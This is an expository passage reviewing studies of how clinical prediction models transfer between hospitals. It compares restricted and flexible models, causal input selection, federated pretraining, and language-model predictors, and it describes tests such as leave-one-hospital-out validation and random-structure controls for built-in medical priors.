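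A hospital without recorded outcomes can still adapt part of a model. *Generalizable Model Design for Clinical Event Prediction using Graph Neural Networks*, by Tariq, Kaur and colleagues, describes a model that links patients with similar billing codes and combines each patient's X-ray or laboratory results with those of the linked patients. At a new hospital, developers keep the trained network and redraw the links to reflect local coding habits. When the researchers moved a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 from Emory University's hospitals in Georgia to the Mayo Clinic, its AUROC was 0.914 with new links based on procedure codes and 0.796 with the old linking rule. With diagnosis codes, the figures were 0.853 and 0.823.

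However, a version that linked patients only by demographic features such as age reached 0.888 at the Mayo Clinic. Adapted procedure codes improved on this, but adapted diagnosis codes did worse than leaving the codes out. In a separate test of predicting blood transfusions on MIMIC-IV, redrawing the links raised AUROC from 0.632 to 0.708, but with only 68 patients the margins of error overlapped widely. Without local outcomes, the new hospital could not tell which set of links to use.

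## Restricted and flexible models compared across hospitals

A hospital that wants a prediction model can use one developed elsewhere or train its own, and either way it has to decide how flexible the model should be. Several recent studies compare these options. They mostly test generic restrictions, such as additivity, so they provide little direct evidence about built-in medical knowledge, but they measure how much performance flexible models lose at a different hospital.

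### Dresden and Boston

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026), Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues trained models on data from a university hospital in Dresden and tested them on Boston patients from MIMIC-IV, then did the reverse. The Dresden data covered 25,062 patients from surgical and anaesthetic intensive care.

The models used 28 inputs, mainly vital signs and laboratory values averaged over 24 hours. The researchers left out drugs, treatments and reasons for admission because these were more likely to vary between hospitals. That choice relied on prior medical knowledge, but it applied equally to every model.

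The study compared six models: logistic regression, a small decision tree, two additive models, and the two most flexible, boosted trees and a neural network. The models predicted death in intensive care, a stay of at least seven days, and a return to intensive care within 72 hours of leaving.

Flexibility improved AUROC only slightly when models were tested at the hospital where they were trained. For predicting death, boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.897 in Dresden and 0.885 in Boston, while the better additive model had 0.893 and 0.876. The table shows how much AUROC fell when models were tested at the other hospital, in units of 0.01.

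| Outcome | Trained in | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Dresden | 6.5 (logistic regression) | 11.5 (neural network) |
| Death | Boston | 6.1 (logistic regression) | 10.2 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Dresden | 0.8 (logistic regression) | 8.9 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Boston | 15.0 (logistic regression) | 20.1 (boosted trees) |
| Readmission | Dresden | 1.2 (decision tree) | 9.6 (neural network) |
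| Readmission | Boston | 4.3 (logistic regression) | 9.2 (boosted trees) |

A flexible model lost the most in every row. Statistical tests by Bohlen and colleagues also favoured the simpler models, but every test used the same two hospitals. The result would probably hold for other patients from Dresden and Boston, but the tests can't show whether it would hold for another pair of hospitals.

### The smallest drop and the best score

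A small drop in AUROC at a new hospital is not enough to recommend a model, since a model that gives every patient the same risk has an AUROC of 0.5 everywhere and never drops. For predicting death, logistic regression had the smallest drop, but the additive model had the highest AUROC at the new hospital in both directions because it started higher. For long stays, logistic regression had both the smallest drop and the highest AUROC at the new hospital. For readmission, each of these two models came first in one direction.

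The drop in performance also depends on how hard the task is at each hospital. In a sepsis prediction example from Rockenschaub and colleagues, a model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU data and 0.769 in Boston. Its AUROC rose even though it did worse in Boston than a model trained there, which reached 0.824. They recommend also training a model at the new hospital, if it has enough patients, and comparing the transferred model with that.

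When predicting long stays, logistic regression trained in Dresden lost only 0.8 points in Boston, but it was still at least 5 points worse than the best local model there. No model scored above 73.7 points in Dresden, so this one scored at most 72.9 in Boston, where the best local model scored 78.4. The same calculation for transfer from Boston to Dresden gives a gap of at least 10 points. Length of stay depends on when staff choose to discharge patients as well as on how sick the patients are, which may be why these predictions transferred so poorly.

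Bohlen and colleagues describe readmission as the outcome that transferred most consistently. However, the best models scored only about 64 points where they were trained, and guessing scores 50. Boosted trees trained in Boston fell from 64.6 to 55.4 when tested elsewhere, losing almost two thirds of their advantage over guessing.

### How many local patients were enough

The researchers then tested how many Dresden patients were needed before adding Boston's data stopped helping. They trained each model on between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 patients from Boston. For predicting death, training on Dresden patients alone became better at about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for the additive model and 4,250 for boosted trees.

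This order follows from the error formula. A flexible model has more variance, so it needs more local patients before the error from noise in their data falls below the error from bias in Boston's. The numbers depend on how the researchers combined the two sources. Even with 4,250 local patients from Dresden, Boston's patients outnumbered them by 13 to 1, so the combined model mostly fitted Boston. Giving local patients more weight, or fine-tuning a Boston model on them, might have kept the Boston data useful at larger local sample sizes.

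The break-even points also come only from comparisons between models of the same type. For choosing between types, Bohlen and colleagues suggest logistic regression for roughly 250 to 2,000 local patients, an additive model for 500 to 3,000, and boosted trees above 4,500.

### Effects that reversed

To find out why models failed, the researchers compared what each had learned about individual inputs. Some effects were much the same in both cities. In the additive models, risk was lowest at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute and at a carbon dioxide pressure of about 40 mmHg.

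A lower percentage of inspired oxygen, the oxygen in the air a patient breathes, meant a lower risk of death in Dresden but a higher one in Boston. Dresden's staff recorded 21%, the level in ordinary air, for patients who weren't on a ventilator, so a low value there often meant that the patient could breathe without help. In Boston, 46% of patients had no recorded value, compared with 1% in Dresden, and the average recorded value was 55%, compared with 31% in Dresden.

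This recording habit explains why a low value was a good sign in Dresden, but it doesn't fully explain why a low value was a bad sign in Boston, where one might expect sicker ventilated patients to need more oxygen.

The albumin result is harder to explain. Higher levels were associated with lower mortality in Boston, as expected from the medical literature, but with higher mortality in Dresden. Average levels were similar (3.2 and 3.0), so comparing only the distribution of albumin would have missed the problem. Bohlen and colleagues suspect a local confounder but don't identify it. Treatment is one possibility, since albumin infusions given to very sick patients would raise their measured levels.

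A rule that higher albumin never raises predicted risk would therefore fit Boston's data and conflict with Dresden's. It would probably make a model trained in Dresden less accurate there and more accurate in Boston, much like the asthma rule in the earlier example. The researchers didn't test such rules but suggest them as a next step.

Logistic regression, the additive model and boosted trees all learned the same reversed directions, so the reversed effects don't explain why flexible models lost more. Bohlen and colleagues infer that flexible models also used subtler local patterns, such as combinations of inputs. That is plausible, but they drew this conclusion by elimination and didn't identify any of those patterns.

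### A kidney study with the opposite result

In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that flexible models performed far better than simpler ones at one outside hospital. They trained three deep networks and two simpler baselines at a hospital in Goyang, South Korea, and tested them at a second Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and on MIMIC-IV. Some versions could use data up to the diagnosis of kidney injury, while others predicted it 72 hours ahead.

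| Model | Goyang, at diagnosis | Chuncheon, at diagnosis | Chuncheon, 72 hours ahead | Boston, at diagnosis | Boston, 72 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.776 | 0.962 | 0.713 |
| Convolutional network | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.759 | 0.963 | 0.648 |
| Recurrent network | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.631 | 0.956 | 0.599 |
| Boosted trees | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.686 | 0.673 |
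| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.779 | 0.630 | 0.620 |

Deep learning had a large advantage only in Boston, and mainly close to diagnosis. In Chuncheon, boosted trees beat all three networks at 72 hours. At diagnosis, the transformer and the recurrent network were clearly better than boosted trees, while the convolutional network was slightly worse.

All five models used the same 51 clinical variables, but the baselines may not have received them in an equivalent form. The transformer and the recurrent network received every measurement with its time, and the convolutional network received an hourly series with markers for missing values. Logistic regression and boosted trees need a fixed list of numbers for each patient, and the main article doesn't say how the researchers created that list from the records. If they used only the latest values, these two models had no information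 about trends.

The choice of patients is a more serious concern. To be included, patients with kidney injury needed at least 72 hours of data before the injury and a stay of at least 96 hours, while those without it needed a stay of only 24 hours. In the Boston data, three quarters of all patients stayed 2.5 days or less. A program that ranked these patients only by record length, guessing among those with longer records, could reach an AUROC of about 0.89. Networks that receive timed sequences can detect record length, which baselines that use a summary might miss.

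This would explain why all three networks scored higher in Boston than at the hospital whose data they were trained on, which is unusual for a move to another country. Stays were longer at the two Korean hospitals, so record length would be less informative there. It would also explain why most of the advantage disappeared at 72 hours, when the models' input excluded the last three days. But at 48 hours the transformer still scored 0.900 in Boston, compared with 0.668 for boosted trees, so record length may be only part of the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their selection may bias the results, but they didn't test how well record length alone predicts kidney injury.

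Even without this problem, the two studies tested different things. Bohlen and colleagues gave every model one average per measurement, so a flexible model could gain only by finding curves and interactions. In the kidney study, the networks also received the order and timing of events. Pike's results suggest that trends in measured values transfer between hospitals, so a model that can use them may have an advantage. The outcome also matters, because doctors diagnose kidney injury largely from a rise in creatinine. A model with data up to the diagnosis can therefore partly apply the definition, which is the same in every hospital.

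Despite their high AUROCs, the transformer and boosted trees also raised too many false alarms in Boston to be useful there without local recalibration. The researchers chose each model's alarm threshold in Goyang and kept it for the other hospitals. In Boston, at 72 hours, the transformer raised an alarm for 93% of patients who never developed kidney injury, and boosted trees did so for 78%.

### Training on several hospitals

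Earlier work had shown that training on more hospitals helps but has limits. In their 2023 study of American, Swiss and Dutch databases, Rockenschaub and colleagues predicted kidney injury and sepsis as well as death. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney injury model trained on the Amsterdam database and tested on eICU. Models trained on three databases usually did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on one. Since developers don't know in advance which single database will suit a new hospital, pooling protects them from choosing a bad one.

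The researchers also tested five training methods designed to help models generalise. One of them, VREx, minimises

total error + β × (variance of the error between hospitals)

so that training favours patterns that work about equally well at every hospital. For kidney injury in the Swiss data, it raised AUROC from 0.683 to 0.754. On eICU, the same method lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656. Another method, GroupDRO, concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest error. It never did significantly worse than ordinary training, but it did significantly better in only two of 12 comparisons. No method was consistently better.

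These methods assume that patterns shared by the training hospitals will also hold at a new one. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that three databases may be too few to identify those patterns.

### Choosing inputs by cause

Another approach uses medical knowledge to choose the model's inputs. A disease's causes might affect patients in the same way everywhere, while its recorded consequences depend on local practice. If so, a model that uses only causes as inputs should transfer better between hospitals.

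In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks, about half of them related to health. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to pick a set of inputs that almost certainly influence the outcome and a broader set that plausibly do. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking as causes. They put obesity in the broader set because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. They classified high blood pressure as a consequence of diabetes.

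In all 16 tasks, models with every available input were at least as accurate, within the margin of error, as models limited to causes of the outcome, both on familiar data and on new groups. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks where the researchers could test it. Hospital mortality was the only task in which accuracy on new groups dropped less for the causal model than for the model with all inputs, and this was because the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

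A simple example shows why a consequence can be worth including even if it is unstable. Suppose an infection's severity x causes organ damage y = x + e, and a blood test responds to the damage, z = y + u, where e and u are independent noise with variance 1. Predicting y from x alone gives a squared error of 1. The best prediction from both is (x + z)/2, with an error of 0.5. If a new hospital's laboratory reads k units higher, that error becomes

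0.5 + k²/4

The prediction from both inputs therefore stays more accurate until k exceeds about 1.4, which is larger than the typical noise in the test. Theory guarantees that causal models do best in the worst case, when inputs can change by any amount, but real differences between hospitals may often be smaller.

Although the experiment covered 16 tasks, it provides limited evidence about differences between hospitals. The diabetes task tested models on new racial groups, and both intensive care tasks used MIMIC-III, which comes from one hospital. For those two intensive care tasks, the strict causal set had only five of 7,491 inputs, so it was bound to lose a lot of information. Nastl and Hardt also write that causal methods might still help predict pneumonia deaths among patients treated outside hospital, where the asthma pattern would mislead a model, and hospital deaths after a change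 in the record system.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to unrecorded causes that differ between places. Suppose frail patients die more often and also get closer monitoring. Monitoring might lower the risk within every hospital, yet hospitals with many frail patients would have both more monitoring and more deaths. A model trained on data from all the hospitals could wrongly estimate that monitoring raises the risk. In a simulation with this structure, ordinary regression estimated the effect with the wrong sign, as did methods designed to find stable patterns, including VREx and GroupDRO.

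Two additions helped in the simulation. One was an input that indicates the hidden cause, even if it doesn't cause the outcome. For example, the number of drugs a patient takes at home might indicate frailty. The other was a summary of each place's inputs, such as their average and spread, which lets the model adjust its predictions to that place. In the chest X-ray studies, recognising the hospital was a harmful shortcut because the models used it as a substitute for signs of pneumonia. In the simulation, information about the place corrects how the model uses another input. This correction could still fail at a hospital unlike any in training.

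Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) report benefits from causal structure in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*. They used an algorithm to search MIMIC-IV and eICU for the direct causes of six outcomes, and used only those as inputs. They trained on patients aged 75 or under and report better results than several other methods on older patients. This tests whether the model works for a different age group, not at a different hospital. The algorithm also counted creatinine as a cause of kidney injury, although creatinine rises as a result of the injury, so the study doesn't show that restricting a model to true causes helps.

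*CAFE* (2026) describes a less strict approach, tested outside medicine. It uses an estimated causal structure to guide a program that builds new inputs from existing ones. On US census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when applied to other states or later years. In two of the three transfers, a method guided only by correlations did worse than a model using the original inputs unchanged. Together, these studies give more support for using causal knowledge as a preference than for deleting every input that isn't a cause.

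### Pretraining across health systems

Pretraining on records from many hospitals could make such choices less important, because the model might learn which patterns all of them share. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, using records from 122,251 intensive care patients at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital. Experts had already converted all the records to the CLIF format.

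They trained a transformer to predict the next event in each record. They then froze it and used its summary of the first 24 hours as input to logistic regressions for 12 later outcomes, such as death, mechanical ventilation and low blood pressure. The table shows mean AUROC.

| Model | Same health system | Another health system | Drop | Gain from training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on recorded events | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
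| Boosted trees on event counts | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.002 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

The transformer's drop was less than a third of the others', but the comparison seems to favour it. The researchers describe fitting the final logistic regressions on each health system's own training patients. A transformer from Boston would therefore have learned from Chicago patients' outcomes before being tested there, while the boosted trees were not adjusted to the new site. A fairer comparison is with boosted trees trained entirely at the new site, which scored 0.793, slightly better than the imported transformer's 0.785.

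Logistic regression lost as much performance as boosted trees, unlike in the Dresden study, probably because the inputs differed. Bohlen and colleagues had chosen 28 measurements that both hospitals record, whereas these models could use 1,344 types of event, including transfers between departments and orders for tests. A linear model can depend on local routine as heavily as a flexible one if its inputs reflect enough of that routine. The choice of inputs may therefore matter as much for transfer as the form of the model.

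Hospitals often can't share patient records, so Burkhart and colleagues also tested federated learning. In each round, each health system trained a copy of the model on its own patients, and a central server averaged the copies' weights. After ten rounds, AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than that of a model trained on all the records in one place.

But pooling the records didn't help much either. With all the local data available, adding data from the other two systems raised the transformer's AUROC by only 0.006. Sites with few patients benefited most. A model trained at the other two systems was generally better than a local one until the local one had about 3,000 patients to train on, with some variation between sites and measures.

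Medical imaging shows a similar pattern. When outside institutions trained and tested the pretrained models from *nnFoundation* on their own scans, gains were largest where data was scarce.

Three health systems are also a small sample for learning what all hospitals have in common. Under the earlier formula, adding hospitals reduces the error from differences between them, but some error specific to the new hospital always remains. Burkhart and colleagues similarly argue that the main obstacle is turning data from varied hospitals into a benefit for a particular one, and they propose further training at the new site. They cite earlier work in which a model pretrained at Stanford quickly matched the best local results in Toronto and Boston after such training.

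### Language models as predictors

General language models have learned medical knowledge from text, including much of what designers build into restricted models by hand. In principle, a hospital could use one to estimate a patient's risk from their record without any training on local outcomes, an approach researchers call zero-shot prediction.

The results so far vary widely. In *MedJev* (2026), a language model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for boosted trees trained on labelled admissions. The difference was within the margin of error, but matching a trained model without any local outcomes is impressive. Trained models were better at predicting several outcomes that depend on how a hospital operates. Medical text describes the dangers of conditions such as septic shock, but it contains little about when a particular hospital discharges its patients.

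Zero-shot language models did much worse in other tests. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), the zero-shot AUROC of Mistral-7B ranged from 0.528 to 0.627 on four MIMIC-IV tasks. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, so this shows little about what the strongest current models can do. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) also reports that zero-shot language models scored far below every trained model, and that asking them to reason step by step lowered their AUROC further. The studies differ in their models, their patients and how they present records, any of which could explain the disagreement.

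Language models did better when researchers trained them on health records. After such training, a version of Mistral-7B predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.887. The AUROC fell to 0.772 when the researchers replaced the written descriptions of events with codes. Shuffling the descriptions among events also made predictions much worse. The model was therefore relying on the meaning of the words, so its knowledge of language is a kind of learned prior.

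That gap probably overstates the value of text descriptions, because a network trained on text is badly suited to symbols it has never seen. In the PORTER experiments, which used smaller models designed for health records, a fixed vocabulary did as well as text descriptions at the hospital where the models were trained, and text descriptions helped only modestly at a new one.

Broad pretraining can thus replace some built-in priors, mainly those about which concepts are related or which values are abnormal, but it doesn't clearly replace all of them. The ICD hierarchy still improved models that Thukral and colleagues had pretrained on diagnoses, though the improvement was small and the pretraining was done at one hospital. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the right direction of an effect. If developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a hospital where patients with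 asthma get extra care, it can learn that asthma is protective, just as boosted trees can. Designers who need the direction to be right still have to impose it as a rule or test for violations.

### The case for training locally

If models lose accuracy at new hospitals and models trained on local data soon match them, hospitals could train their own. Bohlen and colleagues recommend local training wherever there are enough patients. They advise using outside models or data only when a hospital has very few patients or, in rare cases, when a task requires a highly complex model. They also argue that a simple local model often predicts better than a complex imported one, however well the imported model performed where its developers tested it.

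The other studies give this position considerable support. Local training became competitive with about 3,000 patients in Burkhart and colleagues' study, and with fewer than 100 for one prediction at the Chinese children's hospital that Londschien and colleagues studied. A local model also learns what a blank entry or an oxygen value of 21% means at its hospital, which no general medical rule would supply.

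The number of patients can be misleading when an outcome is rare. In Dresden, 5.7% of patients died in intensive care, so 500 patients include only about 28 deaths. One of Burkhart and colleagues' outcomes, a new drop in sodium to a dangerous level, occurred in 0.2% of patients, or about six in 3,000. The break-even point for such an outcome could be far higher than the average over 12 outcomes suggests.

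A small hospital would also struggle to check its own model. Even if it used all 500 patients for testing, leaving none for training, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.85 would be about 0.05, which is too large to reliably tell a good model from a mediocre one.

Local training does not fix the asthma problem either. A local model learns how often asthma patients die under the hospital's current practice, so it would still mislead a doctor deciding who needs intensive care.

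## Tests that show a built-in prior is failing

A hospital that trains its own model must still choose which rules, hierarchies or equations to build in, and a hospital that imports a model needs to know whether that model's built-in priors hold locally. Most tests of a prior compare the same model with and without it, because a model can also do badly for unrelated reasons.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

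Developers who have records from several hospitals can train both versions on all but one hospital and test them on the one left out. They repeat this, leaving out a different hospital each time, until they have tested on every one. Statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* explains that developers have to repeat the same model-building steps in each round. If they chose a prior's strength once, using all the hospitals, the hospital they later set aside for testing would already have influenced the model. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* describes a recent study that avoided this by retuning its boosted trees in each round. The researchers divided Norwegian patients into five groups (four health regions and the private hospitals).

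The table shows an invented example with five hospitals.

| Hospital set aside | AUROC without the prior | AUROC with the prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| Mean | 0.828 | 0.834 | +0.006 |

Developers who looked only at the mean would keep the prior, although it does serious harm at hospital 5. Weighting hospitals by size can make this harm even harder to see. If hospital 5 has 1,000 patients and the others have 5,000 each, the weighted mean gain is 0.017.

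If the version with the prior does clearly worse at one hospital, that is evidence against using the prior there, but developers first have to rule out chance. Both versions score the same patients, so the difference between them is usually less uncertain than either version's AUROC. But with only 30 deaths at hospital 5, a difference of 0.05 could still be noise.

In *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021) used this procedure to test generic restrictions instead of medical priors. They predicted heart failure in 871,687 people from 225 English general practices, leaving out one practice at a time. Their simpler model gave each of eight inputs a straight-line effect. Their more flexible model allowed curves and interactions, which raised the number of coefficients from 8 to 66. They also fitted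 each model with a penalty on large coefficients.

They measured calibration with the calibration slope and the observed-to-expected ratio. The slope corresponds to b in the recalibration formula, so 1 is ideal and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. The ratio is the number of cases divided by the number the model predicted. The last column gives the range in which this ratio should fall at 95% of new practices.

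| Model | Calibration slope | Average observed-to-expected ratio | Range for a new practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.023 | 0.950 | 0.640 to 1.408 |
| Flexible | 0.992 | 0.935 | 0.572 to 1.530 |
| Flexible, with penalty | 1.077 | 0.954 | 0.655 to 1.389 |

Without the penalty, flexibility slightly improved the slope but made the ratio vary more between practices. Adding the penalty removed the extra variation, so flexibility alone doesn't explain it. Discrimination hardly differed between the models. The comparison may have favoured the simple model, because some inputs were missing for over 70% of people and the researchers filled the gaps using only straight-line effects. However, they also found little benefit from flexibility in a stroke trial with few missing values.

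Leaving out one hospital at a time can't reveal a failure that occurs only at a type of hospital missing from the data. If all five hospitals treat adults, a rule that is wrong only for children will pass. Grouping hospitals by region, as in the Norwegian study, can also hide a failure at one hospital by averaging its results with the others.

### What to expect at the next hospital

Suppose a prior raises AUROC by 0.02 at one new hospital, and thousands of patients there make the standard error only 0.004. The p-value is below one in a million, so the gain at that hospital is almost certainly real. But the p-value doesn't measure how much the gain varies between hospitals. If the true gain has a standard deviation of 0.03 across hospitals, the difference between this measured gain and the true gain at another hospital has a standard deviation of

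√(0.03² + 0.03² + 0.004²) = 0.043

Based on this result alone, the gain at the next hospital could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.10. Testing ten times as many patients at the same hospital would move these limits by less than 0.001. Developers also can't confirm from one hospital that the standard deviation is 0.03, so they need results from several.

A prediction interval across hospitals gives a range for the next one. If the measured gains have mean m and standard deviation s over k hospitals, a simple version is

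m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t depends on the number of hospitals and is 2.78 for five. In the example, m is 0.006 and s is 0.031, so the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.10. The confidence interval for the mean gain, m ± t × s/√k, runs only from −0.03 to 0.05. With 50 hospitals and the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to about −0.003 to 0.015, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.06 to 0.07. To narrow it much further, developers have to find out what makes hospitals like hospital 5 different.

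The formula assumes that gains follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when four hospitals agree and one has a very different gain. It also treats chance error within each hospital as a real difference between hospitals. Takada and colleagues used random-effects meta-analysis, which separates the two. For their simple model, the c-statistic (the equivalent of AUROC for the time until an event) had a confidence interval of 0.804 to 0.812 and a prediction interval of 0.756 to 0.852.

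Calibration can vary even more. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of hospital deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. On average, there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted, but the prediction interval for this ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model couldn't tell in advance whether it would predict far too many deaths or far too few.

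Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a model once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They reject the practice of declaring a model valid because its AUROC at one new site exceeds a target such as 0.7.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, shows how predictions can become less accurate over time. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, while the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so checking only how well it ranked patients by risk would have missed the problem. A prior that passes every test today can also fail later if treatment changes.

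de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*, use differences between settings while building a model, with the aim of reducing how much each new site has to adjust it. In the five-hospital example, developers who also cared about the spread or the worst result might drop the prior, or keep it only as a soft constraint.

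### Replacing medical structure with random structure

A hierarchy or knowledge graph can change a model in ways unrelated to medicine, such as by reducing the number of weights or averaging noisy embeddings. To separate these effects from those of the medical content, researchers can replace the structure with a random one of the same size and retrain the model. If the random structure does as well, the medical content isn't contributing.

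*KAT-GNN* includes this control. The researchers predicted coronary artery disease with data from a Taiwanese hospital group. They built one graph of diagnoses and another of laboratory results, and added edges between concepts close together in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary. They then replaced the added edges with the same number of random ones. The table shows averages over 30 training runs.

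| Graph | Measure | No added edges | Random edges | Medical edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | AUROC | 0.7564 | 0.7594 | 0.7649 |
| Diagnoses | AUPRC | 0.3070 | 0.3202 | 0.3244 |
| Laboratory results | AUROC | 0.9227 | 0.9234 | 0.9244 |
| Laboratory results | AUPRC | 0.6710 | 0.6550 | 0.6652 |

The medical edges raised AUROC over random edges by 0.0055 for diagnoses and 0.0010 for laboratory results. For diagnoses, random edges produced about a third of the total gain in AUROC and three quarters of the gain in AUPRC. Without the random-edge control, the researchers could have credited the whole gain to medical knowledge. The comparison also slightly favoured the medical edges, because the researchers had chosen the number of edges that worked best for the medical edges.

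For laboratory results, the model had a higher AUPRC with medical edges than with random edges, but a lower one than with no added edges. A prior can therefore do better than its random control and still make predictions worse, so a fair test needs all three versions.

Similar controls in genetics have often found little benefit from built-in medical knowledge. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) reports that neural networks whose connections follow known biological pathways did no better than random networks with equally few connections, and sometimes did worse. The number of connections taken from biology wasn't always the best choice either. Much of the apparent benefit of biology may therefore have come from having fewer weights to learn.

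*Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* reports that connections from KEGG, a database of biological pathways, predicted inflammatory bowel disease no better than random ones. But only a third of the genes in the study could be linked to a KEGG pathway. A prior that does no better than random connections can therefore be incomplete rather than false.

The result can also depend on how researchers randomise the structure. *NetNorM* describes a test that shuffled the names of the genes in a gene network but kept the pattern of connections. When predicting survival from tumour mutations, the real network significantly outperformed all ten random versions for melanoma and eight of ten for a type of lung cancer. Using ten versions was sensible because a single random network could be unusually good or bad by chance.

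Shuffling a network's connections can leave some of its real structure in place. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* reports results from shuffling the connections in a network of immune-cell signals. Most shuffled networks predicted less well, but some still resembled the original and highlighted the same known regulators. A shuffled control that keeps some of the built-in knowledge makes that knowledge look less useful than it is.

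Controls also differ in whether they remove relevant facts or only the relations between them. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) tests both kinds on language models that generate scientific hypotheses. Comparison with a random graph shows whether relevant facts help more than extra text of any kind. A shuffled graph keeps much of the wording but breaks the relations, so comparison with it shows whether the model uses those relations. In a clinical model, a disease hierarchy might pass the first comparison because it names relevant diseases, but fail the second because the model doesn't use how the hierarchy groups them.

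### Corrupting the knowledge step by step

Developers can corrupt a growing share of the built-in knowledge and plot the error, instead of only comparing the real structure with a random one. For a code hierarchy, they might give 10% of the codes a random parent, then 25%, then 50%, retraining the model each time.

Suppose every rare code has 64 patients, and codes differ from their correct parents by 5 percentage points and from random parents by 15 (both as root mean squares). The table shows the average squared error expected from the earlier formula, in squared percentage points.

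| Codes with a random parent | No hierarchy | Hierarchy, weight fixed at 0.5 | Hierarchy, best weight for each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 25 | 17.5 | 16.1 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 | 18.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| 100% | 25 | 62.5 | 22.5 |

With a fixed weight, the hierarchy's benefit disappears once a quarter of the parents are wrong. If developers choose the weight again for each share of wrong parents, the model relies less on the hierarchy as the hierarchy gets worse, so additional wrong parents do less harm. Even completely random parents then reduce the error slightly, because pulling noisy estimates towards a plausible value removes some noise. A similar effect may explain part of the gain from random edges in *KAT-GNN*.

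If the error barely rises as corruption increases, the medical content isn't helping the model much. If the error falls, the original knowledge is doing more harm than random knowledge would. Vallon and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test by reversing all nine prostate cancer rules. Performance dropped, so the rules passed. Chen and colleagues shuffled ReTA's actions, which tested whether the model used knowledge at the right visits, not whether the knowledge was correct.

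Adding more knowledge can have a similar effect to corrupting it. *KAT-GNN* ranked possible edges by how close the concepts were. Adding the closest 3% to the diagnosis graph gave the best AUROC, 0.7649. Adding 10%, which brought in more distant pairs, gave 0.7526. This was slightly below the 0.7564 without any added edges, though the difference between these two scores was not statistically significant.

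Developers need to retrain the model after each change to the hierarchy. If they corrupt the hierarchy only after training, predictions will probably get worse because the model has learned to depend on it, even if a model trained without the hierarchy would have done just as well. Random corruption also differs from real errors, which tend to cluster. A hospital might use every sepsis code unusually while coding everything else normally, and a hierarchy that still works with 10% random errors could fail for patients with sepsis there.

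### Relaxing the constraint as local data grow

Developers with records from only one hospital can vary the amount of training data. They draw samples of different sizes, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 patients, and train the model on each sample with a hard constraint, with softer versions of it, and with no constraint. They then test every version on the same held-out patients, repeat the draws to reduce noise, and plot error against sample size.

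The prior is suspect if the unconstrained model's error falls below the constrained model's and stays there. In the rare-diagnosis example, the two were equal at n = s²/d², so the crossing point gives an estimate of how wrong the prior is:

d = s/√n

With s = 0.4, curves that cross at 64 patients suggest that the prior is off by 5 percentage points, and a crossing at 400 suggests 2 points. For a soft constraint, developers can check which strength predicts best at each sample size. If the best strength keeps falling towards zero as the sample grows, the prior conflicts with the data. In the prostate cancer study, the curves with and without rules met but gave no sign that the rules were wrong.

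A crossing can be hard to detect when the prior affects few patients, such as the cold patients in the earlier temperature example.

The test also applies only to the hospital that supplied the data. The asthma rule would fail the test at hospital A, although it improved predictions at hospital B.

### Checking calibration where the prior matters

A more sensitive test uses only patients whose predictions the prior changes. Developers calculate each patient's risk with and without the prior and select those for whom the two differ by more than, say, 2 percentage points. They then compare both sets of predictions with these patients' actual death rate. They should do this separately for patients whose risk the prior raises and those whose risk it lowers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

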